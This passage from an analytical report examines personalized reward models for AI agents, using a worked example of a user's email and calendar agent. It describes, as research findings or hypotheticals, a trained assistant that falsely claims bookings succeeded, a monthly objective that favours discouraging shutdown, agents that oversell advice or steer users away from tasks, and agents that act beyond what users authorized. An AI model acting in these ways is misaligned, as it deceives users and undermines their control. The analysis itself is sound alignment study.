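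Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A developer could reward these return visits directly, which would extend the horizon from one answer to several days. They caution that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a model's answers.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how opinions changed over a conversation. Each of 266 people considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some read fixed statements, some debated a chatbot that took a position, and some debated a version that also had information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved much more, generally toward the participant's. Personalization increased both shifts, and either side's position was most likely to change in turns where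 participants told personal stories.

These debates took place in a single session, and nobody had trained the chatbot to earn a higher rating later by changing the participant's mind. The small shifts in opinion therefore don't show how much a model trained that way could change a user's mind over months. They do suggest that, without such training, a personalized chatbot in a short debate adapts to the user more than the user adapts to it.

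### Filtering, limiting influence and rewarding well-being

Williams and colleagues found that using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked only partly. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but instead tried to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting.

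Standard tests can also miss the problem. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most safety tests run before training did not predict which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy test did in the risky-choices setting. Comparing a model's behavior toward different kinds of users, as they did, is more informative than averaging over all users. A developer of per-user models would have to make this comparison across many users' models.

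Carroll and colleagues consider changing the objective itself and compare eight versions of it, all of which have flaws. One version allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop as they would have without the system. This rules out sensational news in the example, but it also rules out a tutor that awakens a student's interest in mathematics. The developer would also need to know how the user's preferences would have developed without the system. Giving a random group of users a system that doesn't adapt could show how preferences develop on average, but not how each person's would have developed.

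A less strict version accepts a policy if the user, in every state they could be in, would rate it at least as highly as having no system. If the news reader would otherwise read balanced news, this rules out sensational news, because the initial user scores it 12 and balanced news 15. If they would otherwise read nothing, worth 0 per turn, it allows both. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other acceptable policy be better for the user in one state and at least as good in the rest. This still doesn't settle the choice between the two, since the initial user prefers balanced news, 15 to 12, and the changed user prefers sensational news, 30 to 15.

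Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers to offer an optional mode optimized for long-term well-being. Training would reward delayed outcomes such as less regret and progress toward the user's goals. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily took personal advice from AI systems but their well-being did not improve.

Delayed outcomes are difficult to train on. If a user has received 200 answers before a follow-up survey, it is hard to tell from the result which of them helped. Users also report regret only after any influence has taken place, and a reader who has come to prefer sensational news might regret nothing. Measuring progress toward goals the user set at the start would avoid this problem, but it would again score the system by initial preferences and could hold people to goals they have good reason to abandon.

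Anderson and colleagues would also let users choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The assistant would have to justify its disagreement briefly, and the user could overrule it. Choosing a coach lets people say in advance that they want the system to influence them. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such a wish, and they suggest adding one. Letting users overrule the coach is a weaker safeguard, because the system may already have changed what they want by the time they do so.

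## Whether a user-specific objective narrows or widens what a system pursues

The news assistant served the same person throughout, but its best choice depended on how many turns its objective covered. Serving one person is therefore different from having a limited objective, though "narrow" can describe either. In the previous section's objective, the expected sum of $r_u(x_t,y_t)$ over $H$ turns, $u$ identifies the person and $H$ sets how many turns count.

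The subscript $u$ identifies whose preferences count. The reward model can score only the outcomes that its input covers, such as the wording of an email alone or also the meetings that result from it. The horizon $H$ sets the period over which outcomes are scored. The formula does not specify who chooses each task $x_t$. The user may request every task, or the system may start some itself.

Replacing $r$ with $r_u$ changes only whose preferences count in the formula. It could still have indirect effects if a reward that fits users leads them to hand over more kinds of decisions, for longer and with less supervision.

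### One reward in two designs

The comparison below is this report's own analysis, and its designs and numbers are invented. Suppose a developer fits a reward to Nadia's choices between email drafts. The reward has two components, brevity with a weight of 0.8 and warmth with a weight of 0.2.

In one design, the system uses the reward to rank drafts. Nadia has decided to attend a project meeting and asks for a reply that accepts the invitation. The system writes eight drafts and shows her the one with the highest reward, a two-line acceptance. It scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.6 for warmth, so its reward is 0.76. She reads it and sends it.

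In the other design, an agent manages Nadia's inbox and calendar for a month and chooses its own tasks. The same invitation arrives, but nobody has told the agent to accept it. The two-line acceptance scores 0.76 and a one-line refusal scores 0.78 (0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for warmth), so the agent declines the meeting. Nadia's preference about wording has decided how she spends her afternoon. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.02 means she is nearly indifferent, with a 50.5% probability of picking the refusal, but an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will decline every invitation like this one.

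| | Draft ranker | Month-long agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | Nadia's | Nadia's |
| Which outcomes the reward scores | The wording of one email | Every message and appointment the agent could act on |
| Period | One choice | A month, in which early actions affect later ones |
| Who starts an action | Nadia | Often the agent |

A real agent would presumably have a component for whether a meeting is worth attending. But Nadia has only ever compared drafts, and those comparisons don't show how much weight that component should get.

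Preference pairs that compare responses to the same prompt don't show which task a user wants done first. They fix the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. That constant cancels when the system ranks eight drafts of one email, but not when an agent compares scores for two different prompts to decide whether to answer an invitation or chase an unpaid invoice. If every invoice task happens to score 0.5 higher, the agent will favor invoices, even though a model that scored them all 0.5 lower would fit the user's choices equally well.

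*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a scenario closer to the month-long agent. Over ten simulated days, an agent helps a user named Jordan buy a computer monitor. Jordan starts the first task by asking about a price. Later, a follow-up that the agent scheduled itself starts a stock check, and notifications about delivery photos and a changed listing start two further tasks. Some tasks become available only because of what the agent did earlier, such as placing the order. The scenario has three versions of the user, who authorize different amounts of work:

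| User | Save a plan | Make the £160 purchase | File a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |
| Planner | Allowed | Ask first | Ask first |
| Operator | Allowed | Allowed | Ask first |

Three people with identical tastes in monitors could want these three arrangements. A reward fitted to their choices between monitors would not show which of them expects to approve the purchase. This seems to matter to users. In a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that dissatisfaction came from the agent doing more than they would have authorized, not from its errors. The paper calls this "delegation regret".

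### The case for a narrower system

A per-user reward makes a system accountable to one person, who can notice when the reward is wrong and correct it. If users' reward models share components, the correction may change only a few weights. If the reward also covers only what the user asked for, it gives the system no incentive to pursue anything else.

Drexler (2019) gives the best-developed version of the last point, for bounded tasks in general, in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He responds to the thesis that a capable system with any of many different final goals would preserve itself, protect its goals and acquire resources. He argues that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with a task bounded in space, time and scope gains nothing from effects that are distant or far in the future. If the objective also penalizes resource use and side effects that people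 care about, stronger optimization should reduce those side effects. Suppose that searching all of Nadia's files would raise a reply's score by 0.05 and that the objective subtracts 0.1 for the search. A system that maximizes this objective will not search the files.

A system with a narrow goal can still have reason to use sweeping means. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system meant only to play the best possible chess could try to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

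Knowing a lot about a user doesn't in itself widen a system's task. Drexler gives the example of translation, which benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives but ends with the translated text. Likewise, a draft ranker could draw on ten years of Nadia's correspondence and still only rank eight drafts.

Drexler also expects optimization for a task to remove abilities that the task doesn't need, much as a race car can't carry many passengers. This fits personalized language models poorly, because best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged and the usual tuning penalty keeps a tuned policy close to its general-purpose starting model. The system that writes Nadia's emails can still do most of what the general model can, so in practice its limits have to come from its permissions and from when it stops.

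The objective can also become broader by including the user's own decisions. Suppose a system can recommend plan A, which is worth 10 if the user follows it, or plan B, which is worth 6. The user would follow A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.9. If rejected advice is worth nothing, the expected results are 4.0 for A and 5.4 for B. An objective based on results therefore favors B, and it would also favor wording that oversells B. Drexler proposes scoring advice by its value if the user follows it, which favors A by 10 to 6 and does not reward persuasion. This choice of objective matters more with personalization, because a reward fitted to a user's approval is useful for getting that user to say yes. Drexler warns that competition may reward systems for appealing advice anyway.

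The claim that the user can replace or correct the system is weaker for the month-long agent. If the agent averages 0.7 a day, it gets 21 over 30 days, but only 7 if Nadia switches it off after day 10. An objective summed over the month therefore favors actions that make her less likely to switch it off. The draft ranker has no such incentive, because its objective ends when it has chosen a draft. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that systems maximizing a wide range of goals with no time limit would seek power and resist shutdown. The agent's objective covers only a month, which is short by comparison. The proofs also describe the behavior an objective favors, which training may or may not produce.

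### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In a 2015 essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two meanings of "learning what I want". An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing those outcomes after the person dies, and over months or years it might adopt subgoals very different from theirs. A narrow learner infers what the person is trying to do now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without creating new ones. It may correct what the person would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their plans with better ones.

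The reward models in earlier sections are near the narrow end, since they mostly learn preferences about answers, such as length, tone and level of detail. Ambitious learning would require much more. Christiano notes that people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about balancing their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases.

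Christiano nevertheless thinks narrow learning could accomplish a lot, because people's current aims include some very broad ones, such as acquiring resources and influence, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. A narrow learner could pursue these with all its ingenuity, which complicates the case for narrowing. An agent that learns that Nadia wants her business to grow has learned only an instrumental goal, but that goal covers a vast range of actions. Christiano's safeguard is that the agent would also learn that she wants to remain in control, and could keep asking her questions as circumstances change. This depends on the agent having a robust understanding of control, which it would not learn from choices between email drafts.

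*What is narrow value learning?* instead defines the term as producing the behavior people want in one domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. By this definition, the draft ranker is narrow and the agent growing Nadia's business is not, even if both learned only her present aims. The two definitions are easy to confuse, but the earlier one concerns the kind of preference a system learns, while this one concerns where the system applies it.

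### Scores for situations the user never judged

A fitted reward returns a number for any prompt and answer, including ones unlike anything the user has judged. To see where that number comes from, add a third component to Nadia's reward for how much of her time a message commits. In every pair she compared, both drafts committed the same amount, because she had already decided whether to go. The predicted gap between two drafts is

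$$w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 \times 0,$$

where each $d$ is the difference between the drafts on one component. Every value of $w_3$ fits her choices equally well.

The fitting method then determines $w_3$. A penalty on large weights sets it to zero, so the agent gives no weight to how full her calendar gets. A method that starts from weights shared by all users, as Meta Reward Modeling does, leaves $w_3$ at the shared value, so the personalized agent manages her time according to other people's preferences. The result could have been worse if the drafts had differed in commitment and the ones that committed less time had also been shorter. The fit could then have treated her preference for free afternoons as a preference for brevity.

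The system can sometimes detect when it lacks information about a user's preferences. In PReF, uncertainty in the direction of the third component would remain at its initial value, $1/\lambda$, because no question tested it. An agent could be required to ask the user before any action whose score depends on an untested direction. This only helps with differences that the components represent. If none of them measures commitment of time, PReF's uncertainty estimate will not reveal that this information is missing.

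Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more general argument against extending rewards in this way. A rater who compares how well two answers follow an instruction is judging only that, not whether either answer is good for their life as a whole. The researchers expect models trained on such judgments to be reasonable guides within the original context but unlikely to generalize beyond it. People construct preferences from reasons, which a record of choices omits. Nadia may like short emails because she is busy or because her clients are. If her clients stop being busy, only her own lack of time would still be a reason to write briefly.

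Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for some tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or solve math homework, they are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as quality against cost, and a single score can represent the result. Other choices involve values that people cannot trade off this way. Someone deciding between two careers may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equal. A scalar reward can only rank them or treat them as tied, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system could then steer the person toward the higher-scoring career before the person has formed any preference. They would have the system help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best.

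Letting the reward depend on the context doesn't fully solve this. A system that adds up its rewards across contexts gains by entering the contexts with higher rewards. Suppose the month-long agent gets a reward of 0.9 a day for easy replies and 0.4 a day for sorting out a disputed bill. Over 20 working days the totals are 18 and 8, so the agent does better if it avoids the dispute or persuades Nadia to drop it. The arbitrary constants in a Bradley–Terry model could create such differences even if she valued both tasks equally.

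Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that has complete preferences between outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but no preference between different sequences. It would work hard on whatever task it had, with no reliable tendency to steer toward other tasks. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this at scale. Preference pairs already have a similar form, since each pair compares answers to a single prompt, and the ranking across prompts comes from using a single numerical score.

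### What behavior leaves open about preferences

Suppose Nadia accepts every meeting invitation she receives. She might want exactly those meetings, have no preference and accept out of habit, or dislike every meeting and reliably choose what she likes least. All three explanations predict the same behavior, though the last is absurd.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. More observation can't help, since the result assumes the observer already knows exactly what the person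 would do in every situation.

The usual solution to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because the three accounts of Nadia are all very simple, while the plausible account, in which she wants some of the meetings and is too polite to refuse the rest, is more complicated. Any plausible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the reward reversed and the planner reversed to match. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot rule out that maximizing a reward that fits the behavior would leave the person with at least half the shortfall that the worst possible policy could cause.

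Reward models avoid the problem by assuming something about the planner. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make random errors but usually choose what they prefer. Anyone who fits it to Nadia's calendar will wrongly infer that she likes meetings. Testing held-out accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because she will accept the next invitation too.

The difference between predicting a user's choices and modeling what she wants matters more for some tasks than for others. A system that ranks drafts only has to predict which one she would pick, which doesn't require a model of her reasons. An agent that fills her calendar for a month acts on assumptions about what she wants. If she usually accepts invitations but would like help saying no, an agent that predicts her choices perfectly can still fill her calendar with commitments she would rather have declined.

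Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it is better to assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that hurried choices count for less than ones made after long thought. This assumption rules out a person who always chooses what they like least, and it could explain Nadia's acceptances as quick decisions to avoid an awkward exchange. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The approach is also consistent with their theorem, which shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary but not which one is right.

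### Standing in for instructions

A user who says "sort out my Thursday" leaves nearly everything open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who give such vague instructions delegate considerable authority over how a task is done, along with the work itself. A reward model can guide those choices by scoring the options, and a per-user model is meant to score them as this user would.

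A fitted reward could make longer delegation practical. Without one, an agent has to ask about every choice on which people differ. If mistakes are independent, an agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 decisions without an error, while one that chooses correctly 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A modest gain in accuracy could therefore persuade someone to check the agent's work weekly instead of daily.

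Current surveys describe assistants that would work this way. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) covers "delegation assistants", which internalize a user's preferences, then plan and act over extended periods. It includes work on adjusting an assistant's level of initiative to the user's habits. The system then also has to infer how much to do unasked, with all the difficulties of inferring preferences from behavior. A user who doesn't object when the agent rearranges a meeting may approve, or may not have noticed. A good fit could also reduce initiative, since a system that recognized a user like the Reviewer would ask more often.

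According to *Work Agents* (2026), between a user's requests, a personal agent has to decide whether to advance an agreed task, ask the user or wait. The survey proposes measuring whether an agent makes the decisions its user would make with comparable information, separately from the quality of its work. For example, an agent could write excellent replies to invitations that its user would have left unanswered.

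### The same arguments with a pooled reward

A developer could build both of Nadia's systems with a pooled reward. The table, which is also this reference's own analysis, shows which steps of the arguments would change.

| Step in the argument | Per-user reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user can correct the objective | Yes, for their own system | No, only the developer can |
| Bounds on the task limit side effects | Yes | Yes |
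| The model scores cases that nobody judged | Yes | Yes |
| Choices don't determine preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Scores for different tasks aren't comparable | Yes | Yes |
| A longer period rewards staying in use | Yes | Yes |
| Scores can replace instructions where tastes differ | Yes, if the fit is good | Rarely |

Most of what makes the month-long agent worrying and the draft ranker safe would remain if they used everyone's average preferences instead of one user's. Even Drexler's proposals for bounding tasks use pooled information. He wants broad models of human approval and disapproval, learned from news, law and fiction, to constrain what a system may do.

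A pooled reward model is trained on data covering many more situations than one person can judge, so it should have to extrapolate less than a per-user model. It also averages out individual quirks in how people choose, but not the biases they share. If most people are too polite to refuse meetings, a system trained on the pooled reward will recommend accepting them.

Personalization makes the most difference to whether users can correct a system and whether its learned reward can replace their instructions. Correction supports the case for narrowing, but only if users can see and change what the system has learned. Replacing instructions supports the case for widening, and depends on a user's reward model predicting that user better than a pooled model would. Tests on PRISM have found little or no such advantage, so existing models offer little reason to delegate for longer. People might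 do so anyway because an assistant sounds as though it knows them, even without the accuracy that would justify it.

A model that fits the user better also gets a wider role only if the developer or the user decides to give it one. A company could use its most accurate per-user model only to rank drafts. The argument for widening therefore describes an incentive, and permissions like those in Jordan's scenario can limit the effect of that incentive.

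### People other than the principal

Suppose the month-long agent can free Nadia's afternoons by moving a weekly call to 7 a.m. for a colleague. Assuming both effects can be measured on one scale, Nadia gains 0.3 and the colleague loses 0.6. A reward that covers only Nadia's convenience would score the move at +0.3, while one that counts both people equally would score it at −0.3.

Personal preferences often include other people. In Christiano's example, a narrow learner has learned that its user wants to make an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. If Nadia gives the colleague's loss half the weight of her own gain, she is indifferent to moving the call, and if she gives it more weight, she would rather not move it. Zhi-Xuan et al. discuss models of this kind, in which one person's utility depends partly on other people's. How well the colleague is protected then depends on how much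 Nadia cares and on whether the reward model has learned this. Her choices between drafts would show her concern only if some drafts were worse for the recipient than others.

A pooled reward does somewhat better, though only indirectly, because its raters include people who have received inconsiderate requests and developers often ask them to judge harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But nobody asked this colleague for their preferences, and a pooled reward can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

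The usual reply is that fixed rules can protect everyone else while the personal reward handles the user's own tastes. A rule offers firmer protection than a penalty. If the agent subtracts a third of the colleague's loss from Nadia's gain, the result still favors the move by 0.1. A rule against rescheduling other people's calls outside working hours prohibits the move, however much Nadia would gain. Rules can also protect claims that users would not support in a survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. The copyright holders could still have a right to refuse.

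Rules work best against harms that someone can describe in advance. Much of what a personal agent might do to other people is minor, legal and hard to list, such as always giving them the worst time slot. Some harms appear only when many agents' actions add up. If 40 people's agents each send the same colleague two reminders a day, the colleague gets 80, even though no agent exceeds a limit of two. Drexler's approval models could catch some cases that no written rule covers, although he notes that they can evaluate only the consequences that the system predicts.

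Someone also has to notice when a rule fails. Only the user can correct a personal system, and the user may be happy with an arrangement that inconveniences a colleague. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined a collection of material on AI agents and found 30 items in which effects on third parties were clearly visible. The people affected rarely had notice, standing, or a way to identify or challenge the action. The paper also notes that the person who grants permission and the person who needs a remedy are often different people. Rules could address this without changing the reward. For example, an agent that moves a colleague's call could be required to tell the colleague that it did so, on whose behalf, and how to have the call moved back.
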